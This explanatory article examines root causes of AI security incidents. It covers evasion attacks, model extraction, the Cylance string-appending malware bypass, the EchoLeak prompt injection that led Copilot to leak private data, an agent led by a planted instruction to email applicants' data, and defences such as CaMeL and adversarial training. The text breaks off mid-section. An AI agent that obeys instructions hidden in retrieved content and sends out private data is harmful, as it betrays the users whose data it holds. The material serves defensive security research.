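# Root-cause analysis of AI security incidents: design choices, untested threat models and unconstrained API access

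## What a root cause is and what counts as an AI security incident

Root-cause analysis is the part of an incident investigation that looks for the condition behind the immediate failure. Investigators do it after air crashes and break-ins to company networks, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent. When an attack on a machine-learning system succeeds, investigators tend to say that the developers built the system in a fragile way, that nobody tested it against that kind of attack, or that its interface gave outsiders too much access. Others reply that no incident has a single cause. We need a few definitions to judge between these answers, because people use "vulnerability", "incident" and "cause" loosely, and some of the disagreement is only about the words.

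### Systems, weaknesses, attacks and incidents

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the EU's AI Act builds on this definition. The model, the trained mathematical function, is only one part of the system. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024), a proposed scheme for reporting AI security incidents, distinguishes the two so that a reader can tell whether an attack affected the model alone or the larger system. For example, a classifier's sensitivity to small changes in a picture is a property of the model, while the number of queries a stranger may send it in a day is a property of the system.

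A weakness is a general type of flaw, and a vulnerability is an instance of one that an attacker could exploit in a particular system. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, publicly catalogs weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and vulnerabilities in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program (CVE). MITRE's *CWE-1039* describes a weakness in which recognition systems fail to detect or handle inputs altered to produce a wrong classification. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, the page for the same weakness in another public database, lists six vulnerabilities, including one from 2025 that allowed spoofing of Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in feature.

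*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization. An attack may fail. An AI security incident is an event in which an attack harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Confidentiality fails when someone obtains information they have no right to, integrity fails when what the system holds or produces stops being accurate, and availability fails when the people entitled to use the system cannot. An evasion attack harms integrity by changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Model extraction harms confidentiality by querying a model to copy what it does.

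AI security incidents differ from other AI failures because they involve an attacker. The OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* describes a real case of each. A British traffic camera accidentally misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a license plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In the security case, someone allegedly sent fraudulent prompts through a dashboard to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. The distinction matters when analyzing causes because a security incident recurs when people learn the method and find it easy, rather than when circumstances happen to repeat, as with an accident.

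Definitions of an incident differ on borderline cases. ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), a European technical specification, reserves "incident" for events in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. If such harm is only plausible, the event is a hazard. Bieringer and colleagues require both harm of that kind and an effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. One version of their definition also admits potential effects, so a flaw discovered by a company's own testers would count. Under the narrower definition given above, the flaw would remain a vulnerability until somebody did damage with it. Pustozerova and colleagues still think near misses are worth learning from.

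Bieringer and colleagues describe the relation between vulnerabilities and incidents as many-to-many. For example, a flaw known as Rapid Reset in HTTP/2, a protocol for fetching web pages, let attackers flood servers with traffic. GCVE records the flaw as exploited and as lying in a component that different products share, so this one vulnerability could have led to any number of separate incidents. One incident can also need several vulnerabilities. Pustozerova and colleagues describe chains of exploits against AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools and with little supervision. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads (prompt injection), gains wider privileges, and carries data out. Closing any one of those gaps would stop that particular attack, so it is awkward to call any single one the cause.

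### How investigators look for a root cause

Suppose ransomware encrypts a company's file server. The last event before the harm is the encryption program starting to run. A contributing factor is any condition that helped bring the incident about, whether or not it was decisive, such as an employee typing a password into a fake login page. A root cause is the underlying condition whose removal is supposed to prevent this incident and others like it. Naming a root cause therefore means making a prediction as well as explaining the past.

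A common way to find what led to the last event is to ask "why" about five times. In IT Brew's *How to conduct a postmortem that makes a company better*, Ray Umerley, an executive at the ransomware-response firm Coveware, explains the method with a case much like this one. His example stops at the third question, and the answers after that are hypothetical.

1. Why did the ransomware run? Somebody had got into the server.
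2. Why could they get in? They had credentials stolen with a phishing message.
3. Why did those credentials open so much? The employee's account still had administrator rights from an old project.
4. Why did it still have them? Nobody checks rights when staff change jobs.
5. Why does nobody check? The company never gave anyone the task.

The company can act on the fifth answer, and doing so would also help against break-ins that don't involve phishing. Umerley complains that many postmortems end at "somebody clicked a link".

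The method doesn't specify where to stop, though, or which of several true answers to follow. A colleague might have asked why the mail system delivered the message and reached a different root cause. Professional practice varies on this more than the shared vocabulary suggests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, calls aviation the gold standard because its investigators almost always study the organizational decisions behind the technical failure, such as maintenance schedules and training. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which classifies 253 incidents involving AI agents, labelers choose one root cause from a fixed list, and where two fit they take the one closest to the agent's decision. That rule is reasonable for a dataset, where labelers have to reach the same answer without a full investigation, but it means that a "root cause"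 in the dataset can be close to where an air-crash investigator would start.

A fault tree keeps the branches that a single chain of whys drops. The analyst puts the harm at the top and works downward, marking at each step whether an event needs all of the conditions beneath it or any one of them. For the ransomware case a small tree might look like this:

- Ransomware encrypts the file server (needs **all** of the following)
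  - The attacker has a working login (needs **any one** of the following)
    - An employee typed the password into a fake page
    - An employee reused a password that had leaked elsewhere
  - That login opens the file server
  - Nobody notices the intruder in time

Either of two combinations is enough to cause the harm: phishing with wide access and no alarm, or password reuse with wide access and no alarm. Engineers call each a minimal cut set, meaning a set of conditions that is enough to produce the top event but would not be if any condition were removed. Wide access is in both sets, while phishing is in only one. Suppose, for illustration, that phishing has a probability of 0.2 in a given year, password reuse 0.1, and wide access and a missed intruder 0.5 each. If the four are independent, the probability of harm is (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.07. Ending phishing lowers that to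 0.025, and ending wide access lowers it to zero. Noticing every intruder would also lower it to zero, so the tree narrows the search but doesn't identify a single root cause. Independence is also an optimistic assumption in security, because an attacker who can no longer use phishing can put more effort into leaked passwords.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a 2024 demonstration by Mylius that applies fault trees to AI incidents, using language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports.

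Both methods work best when the questions lead to a line of code. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53643* concerns aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic. Before version 3.12.14, its Python parser skipped the trailer section of a web request, a block of fields that can follow the body, and an attacker could use this to get a request past certain firewalls. The flaw mattered only where the library ran without its usual C extensions, so even this incident would need a contributing factor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-7783* (2025) links a flaw in form-data, a library for submitting web forms, to an unsafe random function, and names the file and the affected versions. In such cases a programmer can see what the code should do, fix it, and rerun the attack to check that it fails. The fix then protects everyone who installs the new version.

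A further step is to identify the kind of mistake that a single bug represents. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* is a manual for doing this, and the two bugs above are labelled "inconsistent interpretation of HTTP requests" and "use of insufficiently random values". Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE work at MITRE, argues in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that teams avoid recurring work when they fix the pattern.

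A trained image classifier can get a picture wrong even when its code has no bugs, because its behavior comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts together. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) advises investigators of harm from an AI system to look first at what changed since it last worked acceptably. If the previous version would not have caused the harm, the paper recommends then varying the components to see which of them matters. This is sensible after a bad update, but an evasion attack can succeed against a system that nobody has changed for a year, because only the input is new.

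Retraining may make an attack stop working without anyone learning why. One of the sample entries that Bieringer and colleagues supply for their form is an attack that works on version 1.3 of a model but not on 1.2 or 1.4. MITRE's catalog of weaknesses doesn't help much here either. MITRE classes CWE-1039 as very abstract and allows analysts to map real vulnerabilities to it only in limited situations, after careful review. The label means that the system mishandles hostile inputs, which an analyst would already know from the incident.

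### The copied image filter

The copied image filter is an invented incident for testing the competing answers. A company sells a filter that recognizes banned images. Websites send it pictures through an API, the interface through which outside users submit inputs to a model and receive its outputs, and block the pictures it flags. The API sets no limit on queries. An attacker opens an account, sends a great many pictures, and uses the filter's answers to train a second model that mostly gives the same answers. The attacker can inspect and experiment on this copy at leisure, and finds slight alterations that get banned images past it. Many of the altered images also get past the original filter, and the attacker posts them on the customers' sites.

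The company had trained the filter against altered images, but only those whose changes are small in L-infinity, meaning that no single pixel value moves by more than a set amount. The attacker's changes were small in L2, a measure of the overall length of the change, which allows a few pixels to move much further. The copying harmed the filter's confidentiality, and the wrong answers harmed its integrity. The last event before the harm was the filter returning "allowed" for a banned picture.

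Most details of this invented case follow the form that Bieringer and colleagues drew up. They define the root cause as the "underlying reason, design choice, or property of the system that enables the attack". They give two sample answers: nobody had tested the model against an L-infinity attack, and an API allowed unlimited queries, which let an attacker build a copycat training dataset. Elsewhere in the form, they describe a defense against L-infinity changes that did not apply because the attack used L2. An invented case is also convenient because real ones are scarce. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the academic literature on such attacks is extensive but relatively few operational incidents are documented, since attackers mostly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers.

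Investigators of the copied image filter could name any of three causes. The first is fragile design, meaning both that the classifier's answer flips under changes that hardly matter to a human viewer and that the company let this one model decide which images get through.

Another candidate root cause is an omission from the company's threat model, its statement of which attackers the filter should withstand, with which abilities and aims. The threat model left out changes that are small in L2, so the company neither trained nor tested the filter against the attack that occurred.

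Others blame the open API. The company let an outsider collect enough answers to train a working copy of the model, on which the attacker could practice in private. In their view, the root cause is that the company did not restrict what outsiders could ask and receive.

A fourth view holds that the conditions produced the incident together, so none of them is the root cause on its own. On this view, an investigator who singles one out is deciding where to intervene and presenting that decision as a finding.

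The answer decides what the company repairs. Query limits are probably the quickest change, but they leave the filter as sensitive as before. Retraining against L2 changes takes longer and addresses the attack that occurred. A redesign is the most expensive option but could bring the largest improvement. The answer also affects who is warned. A missing query limit matters to one company and its customers, while everyone who runs an image classifier has reason to know about a sensitivity common to such systems. According to the OECD piece, security teams publicize a vulnerability widely if attackers already know it well, and otherwise tend to keep it quiet until the owners can patch it. Keeping it quiet makes sense only if a patch is possible, and there may not be one for a sensitive classifier.

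Somebody has to pay for the damage after an incident, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges insurers to encourage or provide thorough forensic work, partly to handle the claim and partly to inform the underwriters who price such risks. A customer whose website carried the banned images would have a stronger complaint against a company that skipped a standard test than against one whose filter had a flaw that every competing product shared.

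## The view that the cause lies in how the system was designed

People who trace AI security incidents to design point out that the underlying weaknesses are widespread. In a 2025 paper on the gap between AI security and ordinary vulnerability reporting, Bieringer and colleagues argue that these weaknesses are generally independent of the model. An evasion attack, for example, can affect any model that takes outside inputs, whether it classifies images or predicts a number. They see little point in recording that a given model has such a weakness, because virtually every model does. They want reports to describe the particular model and the components around it, and to record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

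Their conclusion is about reporting, but it suggests an argument about causes. Fire investigators don't name oxygen as the cause of a fire, because buildings that never burn are full of it too. Similarly, if nearly all image classifiers are sensitive to small changes, that sensitivity can't explain why one company had an incident and a competitor facing similar attackers did not. The explanation has to be something that differs between them, and many of those differences come from the developers' choices. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green. The harm depends on where someone chose to use the system, because the same error is dangerous in a self-driving car but hardly matters at a supermarket checkout that recognizes apples.

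*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a classification from Microsoft and Harvard, also supports this view. It divides failures into intentional ones, where an adversary works to subvert the system, and unintentional ones, where the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". In seven of its eleven kinds of intentional failure, including altered inputs and model stealing, the attacker breaks no rules of access in the traditional technical sense, because they send queries just as a legitimate user would. An investigator of such an attack has no break-in to explain, and would naturally ask why the system gave a harmful answer to someone who was allowed to query it. The division can mislead, though, because the paper contrasts failures caused by an adversary with failures due to a system's inherent design, whereas on the design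 view a successful attack is usually both.

### Three levels of design

"Design" covers decisions that different people make at different times, so an investigator has to say which decision is at fault. Some decisions concern what the model learns from, which includes the training examples and the features (the measurable properties of an input that the model considers). Others concern how the model treats its inputs, for example whether reassuring evidence can cancel out suspicious evidence. A third group concerns which data and tools the surrounding system lets the model reach, and whether anything checks the model's verdict before the system acts on it.

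Existing classifications blur these distinctions. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scheme of the AI Vulnerability Database, an open-source catalog. The scheme lists "bad features", "insufficient training data" and "adversarial example" as alternatives under "model bypass". The first two are reasons an attack might work, while the third is the attack itself. An analyst could therefore file the same incident under "bad features" or "adversarial example", and developers would learn what to change only from the first. The scheme has a separate heading for over-permissive APIs, which suits people who regard open access as a cause in its own right.

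Claims about some of the three levels are easier to prove than claims about others. Bieringer and colleagues note that a vulnerability can come from polluted data, reused model weights or the code that built the model, and that it may be impossible to prove which was responsible. Decisions about the surrounding system usually leave better evidence, because permissions and data connections are settings an investigator can look up.

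### The Cylance bypass

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers got malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The network used about 7,000 features to score each program file from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). The product installed the model on customers' machines, so the researchers could take it apart and score files as often as they liked. The attacker in the image filter case had to build a copy through queries to get the same freedom. Bieringer and colleagues warn that practitioners tend not to distinguish copying a model through queries from copying its file, because the damage is the same, and that this can hide the underlying cause.

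The researchers noticed that many of the model's features depended on strings, the pieces of text inside a program file. Strings are easy to add without changing what the program does. The researchers also found a mechanism that could override the model's score for certain approved families of programs, including a popular online game. They guessed that the developers had retrained the model around these exceptions, and that this had led it to treat the game's text as a sign of a benign file. When they appended text from the game to a well-known hacking tool, the tool's score rose from −852 to 999. In a sample of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as benign after the researchers added the text several times.

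Skylight Cyber blamed the model's heavy reliance on strings and its bias toward one game, both faults in what the model had learned from. It also blamed the idea of a pure AI product, which is a decision about the surrounding system. The modified files ran on machines that Cylance was protecting, and nothing else stopped them. Skylight recommended a hybrid product that uses machine learning mainly for unknown files and confirms its verdicts with older techniques. According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers published without warning the company because they did not consider the problem a software vulnerability. That fits the view that the design was at fault, since the code was doing what its developers had written it to do.

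BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the technique was not a universal bypass, but defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. To fix the problem, the company added controls to detect tampering with features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. All three changes address the reliance on manipulable features, so the company seems to have accepted that part of the diagnosis in practice. It did not accept the criticism of machine learning, which it still called the most effective tool against malware.

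BlackBerry Cylance reports in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that SE Labs, a testing firm it had asked to check the fix, tried the original bypass technique and some others, and that the updated product detected them all. But Skylight Cyber wrote in the same month that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the attack's success rate as about 85% as reported and 50% in Cylance's own tests, and says it would take little effort either way. It calls some of the design choices uncommon, but describes the over-reliance on specific details as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning. For that reason, its analysts expected no easy solution and thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering. They based this on attacks on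 image recognition, and said they knew of no public evidence on whether program files behave the same way. If they were right, Cylance's choices explain why this attack was so easy and so general, but better features would still have left the product open to some other attack.

### EchoLeak and the mixing of instructions with data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it retrieves relevant material from their mail, files and chats and passes it to a language model. Outsiders can't query Copilot, but they can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve the email later. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that an email could carry instructions that Copilot would follow. Copilot would copy private information from the material passed to the model into an answer, formatted so that the employee's own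 software sent it to an outside server. The employee had to ask Copilot a question but didn't have to click on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025 and the public disclosure to June, and reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. EchoLeak is therefore a serious vulnerability but not an incident as defined earlier. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

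Microsoft and Aim, the company that discovered EchoLeak, described the flaw differently. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Microsoft's official term, "AI command injection", which describes the attack. Writing for Aim, Ravia (2025) blames "design flaws typical of RAG Copilots" in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The argument rests on the principle of least privilege, that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A stranger should have no access to internal files, but could send an email that directed Copilot, which could read them. Aim sold protection for AI applications, so it had a commercial reason to present the flaw as general. But Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about the security of language models, also called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". In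 Willison's view, such attacks are possible whenever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out.

Reddy and Gujral's reconstruction is also consistent with a narrower diagnosis, that the cause was a set of specific gaps in Microsoft's defenses. Microsoft had a classifier for spotting injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a rule about which sites the chat window could load images from, and the attack exploited a gap in each. Advocates of the design view would answer that, even with these defenses, Microsoft's design let hostile text and private data reach the same model. Closing the gaps leaves that design in place, and the next attacker can look for other gaps.

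A language model can't separate instructions from data by itself because it receives both in a single prompt. The application joins its own instructions, the user's question and the retrieved material, and the model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from everything before it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with an older problem, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for something else, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent because prompts have no built-in distinction between data and instructions.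 Developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to give it less authority, but these methods only make the model less likely to follow instructions in that text.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is, and calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises putting ordinary, predictable software around the model to limit what it can do, and giving it no more privileges than the author of the text it is processing. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. This view moves the blame from how the model treats its inputs, which the builder of an assistant can't change much, to what the surrounding system lets the model do.

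### What a redesign achieves and what it costs

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich followed this approach in CaMeL, a design for AI agents published in March 2025. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two language models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague.

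1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, have them summarized, send the summary to this colleague.
2. A quarantined model, which has no access to tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can check a security policy before each use of a tool.

An instruction hidden in the notes can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the notes. A legitimate step can still carry the wrong data, and the policies guard against this. For example, a policy can forbid emailing private data to someone who lacks permission to read it.

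AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such designs, gives agents realistic tasks and plants hostile instructions in the data they read. Researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL there with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. No attacks succeeded, but even without attacks the agent completed only 29.97% of its tasks, less than half as many as an undefended agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes. This can happen because a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in an attached file, lets the file's contents determine a payment.

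Other designs seem to lose fewer completed tasks to their security measures. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduces FIDES, which also tracks where data came from. With policies enforced, no injections succeeded on AgentDojo, and FIDES lost far fewer completed tasks than a basic agent under policy checks. AgentSys completed slightly more tasks than an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues' agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. These comparisons were made by developers of rival designs and may not show CaMeL at its best, but they suggest that the heavy losses are specific to particular versions of the idea.

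A redesign can also have its own flaws. Garby and colleagues describe one way secrets can escape CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes the program to change it. If the condition leaves the variable unchanged, CaMeL adds no mark, and the unchanged value reveals the secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap in systems where several agents work together. They protected each of three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An instruction planted in the database made the last agent email the applicants' data to an outsider as well. The coordinating agent had included the summary in its request to the last agent, which treated the whole request as trusted.

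The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The separation alone produced these reductions, since no security policies were configured. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest of the five models tested. Securing agents this way probably requires some loss of capability. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a related set of designs that deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

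### Naming an alternative that was available

An investigator can blame design after any incident, because any system that an attacker defeated could have been built to withstand that attack. Blaming design in general therefore doesn't explain why a particular incident happened. To explain it, the investigator has to name a particular design decision and an alternative available to the developers at the time. The investigator should also have some reason to think that the alternative would have withstood the attack, with trade-offs the developers could have accepted.

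The case against Cylance's design meets this standard well. In March 2018, sixteen months before the bypass became public, *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides et al., 2018) described a detector that an attacker can't fool by adding things to a file. The detector represents a file as a list *x* of features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and *f*(*x*) = 1 means that it flags the file. It is monotonic if *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x*′ has at least the features that *x* has. A flagged file therefore stays flagged whatever the attacker adds.

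Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a file's features and flags any file that scores 4 or more. Malware with two suspicious features, worth 3 and 2, scores 5 and is flagged. If an ordinary model has learned to give a game's text a weight of −4, appending that text lowers the score to 1 and the file passes. A monotonic model of this kind can't use negative weights, so appending the text leaves the score at 5 or raises it.

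This protection reduces how much malware a detector catches. Incer and colleagues trained their detector on over a million programs, after discarding features that attackers could easily change in either direction. It caught 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files, a detection rate about 13% lower than that of an unrestricted detector. Microsoft, which sells a competing antivirus product, had started using monotonic models in late 2018. They catch less malware overall, so Microsoft runs them alongside its ordinary models. After the Cylance bypass, Microsoft wrote that monotonic models were key to preventing that type of attack. Cylance could also have added a monotonic model, but it would have needed another way to stop that model from flagging a harmless game.

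The investigator has to specify the alternative design exactly, though. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed a similar restriction for neural networks, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that one detector modified this way remained vulnerable to appended content because one of its layers broke the guarantee.

EchoLeak gives a more mixed result. CaMeL wasn't an available alternative, since its developers published it two months after Aim Labs had reported the flaw. Willison had proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023, but it was not yet a tested design for a product of Copilot's size. Microsoft also could not have chosen a language model that reliably separates instructions from data, because according to David C no current model does. The decision that best meets the standard is Microsoft's choice to let mail from strangers into the same prompt as private files, since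 keeping it out required no new research. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in certain contexts. The drawback is that many employees want help with mail from outside. Customers had no such option before the fix, since Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack.

The incident with the copied image filter is harder to attribute to design. A monotonic model depends on changes being easy in one direction and difficult in the other, but someone altering a picture can make any pixel lighter or darker. Bieringer and colleagues note that methods for verifying resistance to evasion attacks are reliable on some smaller models, but that defenses for most larger models are hard even to evaluate. An investigator who blames the classifier's sensitivity would have to name a classifier that does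 the same job without it, and probably could not name one.

Alternatives to letting one model decide alone are easier to find. A second classifier might have helped, but the alterations had already carried over from the attacker's copy to the original, and some would probably have fooled another model too. Sending only the pictures that the filter classified with low confidence to a human reviewer would have missed any it allowed with high confidence. Having a person check pictures from new accounts before they appeared would probably have worked, because the alterations were slight and a person would still have recognized the banned images. This was possible at the time, but it would have meant paying reviewers and delaying pictures. The websites would have had to do this work, which they had bought the filter to avoid.

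## The view that the cause is an attack nobody tested for

An investigator who can't name a better design for the copied image filter can still ask which attacks its developers prepared it for. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example behind the filter's mismatch between L-infinity training and an L2 attack, in a sample answer on its reporting form. The developers in the example had trained a model on altered inputs, using changes of three sizes on a random tenth of the data. The attack succeeded, but the answer records that the defense "was not circumvented", because the attack used the L2 norm.

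People who hold this view argue that the defense may have been sound, and that the root cause is that the threat model left out the attack that came. In the same way, a burglar who climbs in through a window hasn't defeated the lock on the front door. The argument assumes that training a model against one kind of attack protects it from that kind, and that the protection doesn't extend to other kinds. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

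### Measuring the size of a change

A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. An evasion attack adds a change to some or all of them. A perturbation norm turns the whole list of changes, δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), into a single size. Four are common:

- **L0** counts how many of the numbers change at all. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but researchers use it like one.)
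- **L1** adds up the sizes of the changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- **L2** is the ordinary length of the change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- **L-infinity** is the largest single change: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A threat model for evasion specifies a norm for measuring changes to an input and a limit on their size, usually written ε. Developers then try to make the model answer correctly for every change within that limit.

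An L2 limit of 0.5 and the common L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, both sound small, but each permits attacks that the other forbids. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the L-infinity limit allows. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by 0.031 each. The L2 size of that change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit.

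Developers can't avoid choosing a norm by setting one very generous limit. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the general relation between the L-infinity and L2 norms: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞. An L-infinity limit of 0.5 would therefore cover every L2 change of up to 0.5, but it would also let an attacker turn any image into a uniform gray that no classifier could recognize.

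The choice of norm can also change which of two models looks safer. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers according to the sign of the total. Suppose an input has a score of 1, so the attacker must lower it by 1 to reach the point where the answer flips. The smallest change that does this has size 1/‖*w*‖\*, where ‖*w*‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. The table compares a classifier with weights (5, 0) and one with weights (3, 4).

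| Weights | Smallest L1 change | Smallest L2 change | Smallest L-infinity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| (3, 4) | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |

Against the second classifier, an L-infinity attacker can move both inputs by 0.143 at once, which lowers the score by 3 × 0.143 + 4 × 0.143 = 1. L1 distance adds the two movements together, so an L1 attacker does best to change only the input with the larger weight. A tester who used only L2 would call the classifiers equally safe, while one who used L-infinity would prefer the first and one who used L1 would prefer the second.

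### Training a model on attacks

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same arithmetic to explain why evasion attacks work. If an attacker can change every input of a linear classifier by up to ε, the most damaging attack changes each one by the full ε in whichever direction pushes the score toward the wrong answer. The score then changes by ε‖*w*‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of inputs, so thousands of changes too slight to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

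Neural networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the weights with the gradient of the loss. The loss, *J*, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input number increases. With *θ* for the model's parameters and *y* for the correct answer, the altered input is

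*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

The sign function keeps only the direction, so each number moves up or down by exactly ε, or doesn't change if the gradient is zero. This makes FGSM an L-infinity attack. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Adversarial training puts such images into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had the model minimize a mixture of its loss on the original image and its loss on the altered one:

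α *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + (1 − α) *J*(*θ*, *x*′, *y*), with α = 0.5.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training a model on altered images, with new ones generated throughout training so that the attacks kept up with the changing model. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues put this on a more general footing in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their aim was to find the parameters that make the model's worst case as good as possible:

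min over *θ* of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *J*(*θ*, *x* + δ, *y*).

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change within the limit, and the outer part is the developer's problem. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Madry's team approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In its L-infinity version, PGD takes many small FGSM steps and, after each one, trims any change that exceeds the limit. Against the strongest attacks the team tried, the resulting model classified more than 89% of MNIST images correctly, and a second model classified 46% correctly on CIFAR10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. The team concluded that secure neural networks were within reach.

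These results support the first assumption, that a model becomes harder to fool with the attacks it trained on. They also suggest caution about the sample answer on the reporting form. The developers in that example had trained with FGSM, which takes a single step, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, warn that training on weak attacks gives no robustness. A stronger L-infinity attack might also have succeeded, but the attacker used L2, so the incident did not test the defense against L-infinity attacks.

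### Attacks in a norm the developers left out

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked the digit classifier released by Madry's team, using three norms to limit the changes to each image. With L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the limit used in its training, the classifier still labeled 88% of images correctly. Accuracy fell to 35% with L2 changes of up to 1.5, and to 0% when the attacks could alter up to 12 pixels by any amount (an L0 limit). An ordinary undefended network scored 19% on the L0 test, so the training seems to have made the model easier to fool with a few large changes.

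A year later, Tramèr and Boneh trained their own L-infinity models, and so did Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. The table gives the accuracy of models trained only against L-infinity attacks, with the attacker's limit in brackets.

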